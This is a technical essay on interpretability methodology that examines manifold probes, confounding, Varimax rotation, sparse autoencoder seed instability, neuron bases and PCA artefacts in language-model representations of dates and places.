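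For places, three features were considerably more predictable than the rest, consistently across layers. A flat map would need only two, one for each coordinate, so the surface representing places appears to be curved. The best of these features also had a higher R² than direct probes for latitude or longitude. The paper's text attributes this to "the time representations", evidently by mistake, since its figure compares latitude and longitude only with the features of places. The higher score was close to guaranteed, because the search covers latitude and longitude among its possible functions, so the best feature should score at least as well as both, apart from sampling error and the effect of the penalties. The comparison does show that for places, unlike for years, the usual human coordinate is not the most readable function.

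These scores measure how well a feature can be read from an activation, not how much of the activation the feature explains. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show the difference with small networks trained to report a position in a square. A linear probe recovered the position with an R² of 1.000 in two versions of the training, but the position explained 99% of the variance in one version's activations and 78% in the other's. Their measure of explained variance is also linear, so a concept on a curved manifold would score low even if the model encoded it faithfully. The Manifold Probe could avoid that problem, because its features already follow the curve. The sum of the squared lengths of the directions u, divided by the total variance of the activations, would give the share that the curve explains. That share may well be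 small in a language model, since a song title carries much information besides a date.

### Sample size against dimension

The search can adjust the target as well as its 4,096 weights. Without the penalties, it would be canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique that finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate best with each other. The technique is notorious for finding strong correlations in small samples. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* compared brain connectivity with symptoms of depression and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, which dropped to approximately 0 in the test data. The study had about 1.3 people per variable, and it had selected those variables from about 30,000 because they correlated with the same people's symptoms.

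The problem is widespread in that field. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* collected 100 such analyses from 31 publications and predicted the strength of the reported correlations from the number of samples per variable alone, with an R² of 0.83. Theory predicts a similar effect. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional normal vectors* (2014) describes how, for two independent sets of measurements with many variables relative to the sample size, the sample correlations spread over a range of values even though the true correlations are all zero.

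If Llama 2-7b's activations were pure noise, a linear probe fitted without a penalty would still have an R² on its fitting data of roughly the number of weights divided by the number of examples.

| | Songs, films and books | US places |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used for fitting | about 14,750 | about 8,690 |
| Examples per dimension of the activation | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| R² on the fitting data from noise alone | 0.28 | 0.47 |

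Letting the probe choose its target as well would raise these figures slightly. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports that introductory texts recommend 10 to 42 subjects per variable for canonical correlation analysis, and both datasets have fewer. But Modell penalises both sides of the fit and reports R² on thousands of works and places held out from it. Overfitting lowers held-out R², so having too few examples is more likely to hide a weak feature or distort its curve than to produce a false feature that looks strong.

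Modell lists as a limitation that the method assumes many more examples than dimensions, which might mean tens of thousands for the largest current models. When fewer are available, Modell suggests principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most. This can lose information about the concept if the concept accounts for little of the variation. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their linear probes to different numbers of principal components and found that the probes needed far fewer components to put places and dates in the correct order than to predict their values accurately. They also noticed that the first several components mainly separated the types of entry, such as songs from books. A researcher with 500 songs might therefore recover the order of the years but lose the finer bends in the curve.

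### When the concept goes along with other things

The independence assumption is plainly false for release years, so more data does not help. Artists work for a few decades at most, genres come and go, and the shares of songs, films and books in the dataset change over time.

In each round of the alternating procedure, the new function is the probe's average reading for each year, which includes the contribution of everything else in the input. If ξ is independent of z, this extra contribution is the same for every year and is absorbed into the intercept. Otherwise, the method recovers φ(z) plus the average of η(ξ) among works from year z, so part of the estimated curve reflects the changing mix of works rather than how the model represents time.

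A model might not represent dates at all but have one direction that marks disco. If a tenth of the works come from the 1970s, a fifth of those are disco, and no other decade has any disco, then the function of the year that a probe can best read from the activations is high in the 1970s and low otherwise, with an R² of 0.18. Testing on held-out works wouldn't reveal that the model doesn't represent dates, because the held-out works from the 1970s are disco just as often. With a few more genres, each with its own period, the Manifold Probe would return several smooth features of time even though the model had none.

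There are signs of this in the data Modell used. When Gurnee and Tegmark left all the films or all the books out of the fitting, the errors grew, but the probe still ranked the missing works well by date. They suggest the predictions were off by a constant amount because the types of work are not spread evenly over time. If so, the probe had been using the medium to adjust its estimates. Splitting the data by creator, as they did, doesn't make artist and year independent either.

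A similar problem affects places. Gurnee and Tegmark note that about a quarter of the entries in their world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and that the United Kingdom had more railway stations than any other country. A probe could therefore recover a location from a word in the name, or associate railway stations with the United Kingdom's position on the map.

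Experiments on other concepts confirm that a probe can score well despite this kind of mixture. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compared probes in four settings where the concept was correlated with an irrelevant attribute, such as a person's occupation with their gender. In three of the four, probes with equivalent accuracy on held-out data differed up to several-fold in how strongly they reacted to the irrelevant attribute. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to it. One of the attributes was whether a product review was in the first person, which has no connection to sentiment in ordinary reviews. When the training data linked the two, the probes picked up first-person writing at least as much as negation, which does occur more often in negative reviews. The effect depended on the correlation in the analyst's dataset rather than the natural association,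 and training on data without that correlation removed the systematic effect.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a case that looks much more like a manifold. The activations cleanly separated depths of nested brackets, but the probe relied partly on the bracket character and did not generalize to characters left out of the fitting. For a feature of songs, the equivalent test is to leave out a medium or a genre, which is harder to pass than a test that holds out a random half of the same collection.

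Sometimes the probed attribute correlates with another numerical one. A person's year of birth, for instance, narrows down the year of death considerably. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even simple probes scored well on numerical facts about people and places, but that these scores may come from a different attribute than the one the analyst meant to probe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem with probes for yes-or-no concepts, which often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

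Klein's result suggests one way to separate the year from medium and genre, which is to sample the same proportions of songs, films and books in each year. That works for medium, but genre is harder to balance because there are few disco songs from the 1990s, for example. An analyst can also model the correlates. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an encoding probe, which predicts activations from a set of features and controls for the correlations between them. An analyst could do something similar in Modell's framework by adding terms for medium and genre alongside φ(z), as long as the data vary enough to distinguish them from the year.

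Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts before running any experiment, projected those concepts' directions out of the activations, and refitted the shapes. They call a shape "owned" if the evidence for it increased after the removal and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, concept and other settings, only 19% had an owned shape. This suggests that many shapes found by probing belong to a neighbouring concept, though the test is strict. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so removing the directions for that product also removes those for the digit. Kumar and colleagues say they expect an inherited verdict in such cases.

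Release years have the same difficulty, because anyone who knows the artist knows the year to within a decade or two. Removing everything about the artist would therefore also remove most of what the model represents about the date. That would not show that the date was never there, since a model might well work out the year of an obscure song from its artist and genre and then use that estimate, as a person would. A milder check would be to fit the probe separately to songs, films and books and compare the curves. A curve that reflects the mix of media should change or disappear.

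### What "an interpretable set of features" covers

According to the abstract of Modell's paper, the manifolds in both datasets "linearly represent an interpretable set of features". The R² values support much of this claim. For works like those in the dataset, one can read several functions of the release year from Llama 2-7b's activations, and the year itself is the most readable. Each function is also easy to inspect because anyone can plot it as a curve over known years.

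Some of that clarity comes from the analyst's choices, however. If the model represented how late a song came in its artist's career, the probe would find only the average of that quantity for each year, which would look like a feature of time. The analyst also chooses to favor smooth curves. A feature that distinguished even years from odd ones would be heavily penalized, so its absence from the results is not evidence that the model lacks it, and the smooth curves are not evidence that the model treats time as continuous. If the probe were fitted to hours instead, ordinary splines would not force the curve to return to its starting point after twelve o'clock, so a closed loop would be evidence about the model. Splines designed for cycles would force the curve to close whatever the model represented.

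The method can discover the number of readable features, their relative strength and their shape within these limits, because the analyst doesn't supply them. Describing the features is a separate step. According to the paper's appendix, the Varimax rotation "makes the features interpretable", so the description depends partly on a choice of axes made after the fit.

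## Choosing among feature sets that fit equally well

Changing the axes gives a different list of features for the same curve, and the new list can fit the activations exactly as well. The analyst then has to choose between lists that suggest different labels.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of works from the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and a probe returns two features with these values for the four decades:

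f₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and f₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1).

The first is easy to label, since it is 1 before 1980 and −1 afterwards. The second alternates, and an analyst might put it down to a fashion that comes back every twenty years. Now take the sum and the difference of the two features and divide each by √2. Apart from a sign, this turns the axes by 45 degrees:

g₁ = (√2, 0, 0, −√2) and g₂ = (0, √2, −√2, 0).

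The first of these contrasts the sixties with the nineties and the second contrasts the seventies with the eighties, so neither represents the recurring fashion any more. Both the original pair and the new pair meet the Manifold Probe's requirements, because in each pair the features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. On a plot with one feature along each axis, the four decades are the corners of a square for either pair, but the new square is rotated by 45 degrees. If u₁ and u₂ are the directions that go with the original pair, then (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 go with the new pair. For each decade, multiplying each feature by its direction and adding the results gives the same vector with either pair.

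Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations can determine it uniquely, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many explanations of neural networks fail this condition. In the example, the plane and the square are identifiable under the additive model, but the axes are not. More songs would locate the corners of the square more precisely but wouldn't help determine how to rotate it.

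The Manifold Probe returns one set of axes because it looks for the most readable function first. Suppose a linear probe reads f₁ with an R² of 0.8 and f₂ with an R² of 0.4, and these are the most and least readable functions in the plane. Without penalties, g₁ and g₂ would each score 0.6, so the method would return f₁ and f₂. But readability depends on the rest of the activation as well as the concept. If an unrelated concept caused more variation along u₁, the order could change while the square stayed the same. And if two features are equally readable, so is any rotation of them, which is why Modell proves that the fitting procedure converges to a unique set of features only when there are no ties. Near-ties are likely among the weaker time features.

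### What Varimax maximises

Modell rotated the features with Varimax, a method that the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the criterion. For n examples and features g₁ to g_d, Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

V = Σₖ [ (1/n) Σᵢ gₖ(zᵢ)⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ gₖ(zᵢ)² )² ].

The expression in the square brackets is the variance of one feature's squared values. Every squared value of f₁ and f₂ is 1, so the variance is 0 for both. The squared values of g₁ are (2, 0, 0, 2), which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. g₂ has the same variance, so V rises from 0 to 2. Rotating f₁ and f₂ by an angle θ makes this variance sin²(2θ) for each feature, which reaches its maximum at 45 degrees.

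Rotation keeps the average square of each feature at 1, so V can increase only if the features have a few large values and many near zero. People find such features easier to describe, because they can name the few examples with large values and ignore the rest. Kaiser suggested a variant of the criterion that first rescales each example so that its squared features add up to 1. The standard function in the statistics package R does this by default, but Rohe and Zeng do not. Rescaling makes no difference to the four decades, but on real data the two versions can give different axes.

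### Decades and states in Llama 2-7b

Modell applied Varimax to the top five time features and the top 32 features of US places at layer 16. The rotated time features separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the rotated place features were concentrated on single states. Before the rotation, the year was the most readable function. Afterward, no single feature represents it, and recovering it requires adding up several rotated features.

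Separating decades is easier than it sounds. Even the parabola from the first section, whose two features look nothing like decades, allows a straight cut between the seventies and all other years. This is because the product (year − 1970)(year − 1980) is negative only between 1970 and 1980, and it expands to a weighted sum of the year, its square and a constant. The parabola allows an equally clean cut around 1973 to 1983. Individual works are also much less separate than the fitted curve suggests. The held-out R² values for the time features are between 0.34 and 0.44, so the typical prediction error is between three quarters and four fifths of the feature's own standard deviation, and many works from neighbouring decades must overlap.

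The number of features also affects which names fit them. Five features are too few to give each of seven decades its own, and rotating ten would probably have produced narrower peaks that needed other names. The same goes for the 32 place features, which have to cover 48 states. Many patches of the map of the right size would mostly cover one state, so a feature concentrated on such a patch could match a state by chance. A feature that changed abruptly at a state border, for example between towns on opposite banks of the Mississippi, would be stronger evidence for states, though the penalty on wiggly functions discourages such jumps.

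### Whether rotation can recover real factors

Psychologists argued about this choice long before language models existed. They used factor analysis to reduce exam results to a few abilities, then rotated the factors until they could name one "linguistic" and another "logical-mathematical". In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, every rotation fits equally well. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asked of factors that can be rotated freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" On this view, Varimax, a common rotation method, only picks the version that is easiest to interpret.

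Rohe and Zeng think that Varimax can do more. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables look the same from every angle only if they are Gaussian. If two independent features are usually zero and occasionally large, their scatter plot forms a cross, because they are rarely large at the same time. If the plot has been rotated, the rotation can be read from the angle of the cross's arms, and Varimax turns them back onto the axes. Rohe and Zeng found such arms in data recording which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

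They prove that the method recovers the original factors if these are independent and leptokurtic, among other conditions. A variable is leptokurtic if its kurtosis (the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean, divided by its squared variance) is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Any variable that is exactly zero more than five sixths of the time is leptokurtic, so a feature that is on in one of seven equally common decades and zero in the others would be too.

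The four-decade example does not meet the condition. The features f₁ and f₂ have a kurtosis of 1 and are independent, so a work with f₁ = 1 is equally likely to have f₂ = 1 or f₂ = −1. After the rotation, g₁ and g₂ have a kurtosis of 2 and are no longer independent, because g₂ is zero whenever g₁ isn't. If a model had built its representation from two independent yes-or-no properties, Varimax would have turned the axes as far from those properties as possible, and the resulting features would have been easier to label.

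Modell's time features do not satisfy the independence condition either. They are all functions of the same year, so a work's value on one feature narrows down its values on the others. Rohe and Zeng extend their results to data in which each item belongs to exactly one group, which is closer to the idea of separate decades, but they recommend not subtracting averages from such data, and the Manifold Probe's features have a mean of 0 by construction. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis under which Varimax succeeds or fails. A larger number of factors can be a problem, so these conditions matter more for 32 place features than for five time features. Modell says only that rotation can make the features easier to interpret, and the theory does not support a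 stronger claim here.

### Sparse autoencoders trained more than once

Sparse autoencoders also choose axes by requiring few active features, but they typically look for thousands more latents than the space has dimensions. Their training starts from random weights, generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed between runs. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their latents. They concluded that the set of latents an autoencoder finds is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

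Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI. Every run received the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent pointing in a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These numbers look better than the 30%, but they come from a different model and a dictionary one-eighth the size.

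Gerasimov and colleagues counted two directions as similar if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come that close, so a match is evidence that two directions are related. But the standard is loose for an analyst who cares about axes. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the directions for f₁ and g₁ have a cosine of 0.707 and would count as a match, although they led to different labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable share falls as the threshold rises.

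Latents that rarely reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents, and they more often responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, but in only 11.3% of those for stable latents. Switching them off had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable latents. Their share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens of training.

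Rotation explains at least some of this instability. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents approximated the unstable latents of other runs well, so the runs found roughly the same region of the space but divided it up differently. This overlap is less surprising because the region is large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore also built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly all runs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane, but the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can cover a plane. They caution that unstable latents in a real model may not all arise this way.

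A reproducible dictionary isn't necessarily a better one, because a method's own restrictions can make it return the same answer every time. An older type of SAE, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit on the number of active latents, had 81% stable latents and only 0.3% unstable ones. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type at nearly the same number of active latents.

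Analysts also choose the size of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that latents change with dictionary size and argued that they are not canonical units of analysis. A small dictionary might have one latent for music of the 1970s, and a larger one separate latents for disco and punk. Neither would be wrong, but reporting only one would mislead readers about how finely the model divides up music. Choosing how many features to rotate with Varimax raises the same problem.

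### Single neurons as the natural axes

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its neurons define axes that do not depend on a seed or a rotation. One such function replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by taking the sum and difference as before, (1, −1) becomes (0, √2). The function leaves these values unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the network computes, whereas rotating the residual stream need not.

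That gives neurons a special role in the computation, but each neuron could still have several meanings. Researchers who recently revived the case for neurons have judged this in different ways. Cammarata counts a neuron's "jobs", treating its positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees ordinary generalisation here, but a stricter judge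 could count two or three jobs. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Tools and models have improved since, but a change in what counts as one job could also explain some of the difference.

Shone and Dunlap examine both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has two unrelated triggers but a single effect. They find that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but many neurons could still have unrelated triggers. A label such as "adds John" would describe this neuron's effect well, but it would not make it easy to guess which texts activate the neuron.

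Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and group the resulting patterns into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. They also report some neurons with unrelated meanings, and accept that this judgment can depend on what counts as a single concept.

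Even if nearly every neuron has one meaning, describing an activation may take a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their prediction error from rising more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had reported after removing weak activations. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The researchers have not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

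Learned directions have the advantage that an analyst can fit them to the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. What neurons detect also depends on the size of the network, much as what latents detect depends on the size of the dictionary. In Cammarata's image networks, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

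None of this determines the axes of Modell's time features, which are in the residual stream. But each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to that stream, so an analyst could find the neurons that write most strongly into the time subspace and check whether their vectors line up with the rotated features, the original ones or neither.

### Reporting more than one feature set

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed when too many fit. Requiring sparse features is one such restriction and usually yields a single answer, but the analyst then needs a reason to think the model's own features are sparse. Without one, it makes sense to report separately the results that hold for every choice of axes. When the feature sets differ only by a rotation, these results include the number of dimensions, the fitted curve, the distances between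 years along it, and the sum of the features' R² values (exactly if the fit is unpenalised, approximately otherwise).

A report on the features should also give the rule that selected the axes, the number of features in the rotation, and the scores before and after it. For the time features, this would show the highly readable year alongside the five less readable peaks. Refitting on different random halves of the works would show how far the subspace and the axes each move. If only the axes move, the labels are unreliable even though the subspace is stable. For a latent, the equivalent is how often it reappears across seeds, reported with the similarity threshold and the dictionary size.

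An analyst can also word a claim so that it holds for all the feature sets that fit equally well. In the four-decade example, "The activations distinguish the sixties from the nineties" is true for both pairs of features. "The model has a feature that contrasts the sixties with the nineties" depends on choosing the second pair. An analyst who had stopped at the first pair would instead have described a fashion that returns every twenty years.

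## Reading circles, curves and maps in a plot

The distances between years along a curve don't depend on the choice of axes, but nobody can look at a curve in 4,096 dimensions, so researchers plot two or three dimensions at a time. These plots can show months in a ring, years along an arc and cities roughly where they are on a map. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found is probably the best-known example. The more likely a shape was to appear anyway, the weaker it is as evidence that the model's structure matches a human concept. Viewers may overlook this because they recognise the shapes at once.

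### From activations to a picture

Researchers usually make these plots with principal component analysis (PCA). In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used it to plot the twelve months in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and saved the activation at the last token, a vector of 2,304 numbers. PCA subtracts the average of the twelve vectors from each one, then finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting each month by its position along the first two components keeps as much of the variance as a flat picture can.

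The calculation doesn't use the names or the order of the months, so a ring can't appear merely because the analyst asked for one. But PCA depends only on variances and covariances, which very different data can share. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

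The plot depends only on the dot product of every pair of vectors, which measures how similar they are. For twelve months, these dot products fill a 12 × 12 table. An eigenvector of the table is a list of twelve numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. If the average vector is subtracted first, each eigenvector gives the months' relative positions along one component, and its eigenvalue gives the variance along that component.

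### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0.2 to the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The same calculation gives an eigenvalue of 0.8 for (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, 2.2 for the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), and 0.2 for the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1).

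Subtracting the average removes the constant pattern. The two contrasts then account for the most variance, and plotting the seasons along them puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, and the plot captures 1.6 of the remaining 1.8 units of variance, or 89%. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the rotation of the circle is arbitrary.

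The circle in this example follows from the similarities between seasons, without any information about weather, calendars or a language model. Not every set of similarities produces a circle. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbours only 0.2, the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue after centring, 1.1, and the main component would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

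The argument works for a cycle of any length. Let C(d) be the similarity of two values d steps apart, with C(d) = C(−d), and take the wave cos(kx), where x is the position in the cycle and k is the angle per step. A wave that fits once into twelve months has k = 30 degrees. Multiplying the wave by the similarity table gives

Σ C(d) cos(k(x + d)) = [Σ C(d) cos(kd)] × cos(kx),

where both sums run over all the steps d around the cycle, and the sine terms cancel because steps forwards and backwards have equal weight. The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and points whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of one angle lie on a circle.

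### The similarities in ordinary text

Karkada and colleagues argue that text supplies similarities of this kind. They counted how often pairs of words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia and compared each count with what chance would produce. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, the table entry is

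M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))].

Two words that occur together 1.5 times as often as chance would predict have an entry of 0.4. For two months, the entry depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so April and May have about the same entry as October and November.

Algorithms such as word2vec choose static word vectors, or word embeddings, whose dot products match the table M about as closely as the available dimensions allow. The months' embeddings should therefore form a circle, and they do. Karkada and colleagues leave out "May" when they compute the components, however, because its other meaning ("you may go") shifts its embedding away from the other months' pattern.

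Their theory also predicts the structure beyond the first two dimensions. The similarities fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, so slow waves have more variance than fast ones. The first two components complete one cycle per year, the next two complete two cycles, and so on. In three dimensions the ring therefore bends up and down like a crisp, just as the alternating pattern raises and lowers the four seasons in turn. The theory explains such "ripples" as harmonics of one regularity. Researchers had noticed them before and might otherwise have looked for a separate meaning in each.

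The months in Gemma 2 2B also form a ring that closely matches the prediction. The exception is May, which shows that activations reflect more than word counts. When the prompt is only the word "May", its point stays out of line through all the layers. When "The month of the year is" comes before it, the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses the context.

For maps, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the similarity of two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. The predicted components vary slowly across the country, and so do those of word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. They compared the components by eye and left out the largest one in Gemma 2 2B because it mainly picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia. If they had plotted the first two components, one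 axis would have shown mostly the number of tokens in a state's name.

Karkada and colleagues could read years from word embeddings with a linear probe, and they prove that the error falls as the probe uses more components, because each faster wave adds finer detail. This would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed few components to put dates in order and many more to predict them accurately. The word-embedding result also means that a linear probe can read a timeline from vectors that no language model has processed.

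### Horseshoes, ripples and random walks

A range of years has a beginning and an end, so its waves do not join up into a loop. In the theory, the first component rises through most of the range, while the second is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse, since its sign is arbitrary. Plotted against each other, the two components form a horseshoe. The parabola from the first section is a simple example of this shape.

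A horseshoe can appear even when the data contain no regularity beyond gradual change. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied PCA to the path of a point that takes random steps. When the dimensions far outnumber the steps, component k of a long walk follows the wave cos(πkt/n), where t is the time and n the number of steps. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

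The first two components of this walk are cosine waves, the second with twice the frequency of the first. If x is the cosine of an angle, the cosine of twice the angle is 2x² − 1, so plotting the second wave against the first gives a U-shaped parabola. A model that started with the activation for 1950 and added a random change for each later year would produce much the same curve. Neighbouring years would have similar activations because they share most of the changes. The curve would show the real order of the years, but its bend would not represent anything more about them.

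This problem also arises in neuroscience. In a 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations", Shinn found that PCA yields waves from signals that are merely smooth, or from copies of one brief signal shifted in time. Dyer and Kording, discussing that paper, conclude that any result from such methods is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". Physicists know the mathematics behind this effect from systems that involve no concepts. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) connects the components of lattice models, in which every site obeys the same rules, with the standard waves of Fourier analysis.

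*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that in phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slower components explain more of the variance. The paper contrasts this with a network that learned facts about atomic nuclei, where the first two components of the proton numbers separated even from odd. That split is a better reason to look for a meaning, because alternating from one number to the next is the fastest possible wave, and smoothness alone would put it last.

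For months and years this check doesn't help much, because the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts the same order, with the slowest waves first. PCA produces the waves whichever explanation is right. The explanations differ in why neighbours are similar, which is because of shared steps in a random walk and because of what people write about in text. An analyst can report that similarity as a finding about the model, but should hesitate to label the second component "distance from the mid-eighties" or the third "periods of change", since almost any gradually changing sequence would have similar components.

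Departures from the smooth curve can be more informative. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve of word embeddings for years has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. In Gemma 2 2B, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because the model reads each digit as a separate token, so the similarity reflects how people write numbers.

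### Taking the months out of the table

If the ring came only from sentences such as "open from April to May", it would reflect a writing habit rather than anything about the time of year. Karkada and colleagues tested this by resetting every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value expected by chance, while keeping the months' entries with all other words. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment didn't delete any text.

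Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a ring in calendar order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Because the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, they can keep only patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

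This makes the ring more interesting than a list of neighbouring months, because the ring connects the months to snow, holidays and hurricanes, which are part of what people mean by the time of year. But static word vectors have the same ring, and *World Properties without World Models* reproduced emotion scores from such vectors too. A result that can be derived from word counts is weak evidence that the language model does more than record those counts.

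### Shapes from the text and shapes for a task

A model can also form a circle because its task requires one. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases using small networks whose inputs they fully controlled. In the first experiment, each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Before training any network, they ran PCA on the twelve entries for the months and found a circle. They then trained a network to compress the 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them, and its directions for the months also formed a circle.

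The experiment also shows that overlap between directions in superposition, which the first section treated as a disturbance, can help when words tend to occur together. "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, so the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the network rebuilt that word better with its context than without it. Sharing directions is mainly useful when the network has few dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues allowed more, the months' directions became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals kept their order for longer. The text was the same throughout, so whether a shape appears depends on the size of the network as well as on the data.

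In two other experiments, the inputs had no such correlations. One network learned addition on a cycle, as on a clock face, and another learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once in the data. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for the coordinates, the map network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%. The corresponding changes to the addition network lowered its accuracy from 100% to 94% and 3%, respectively.

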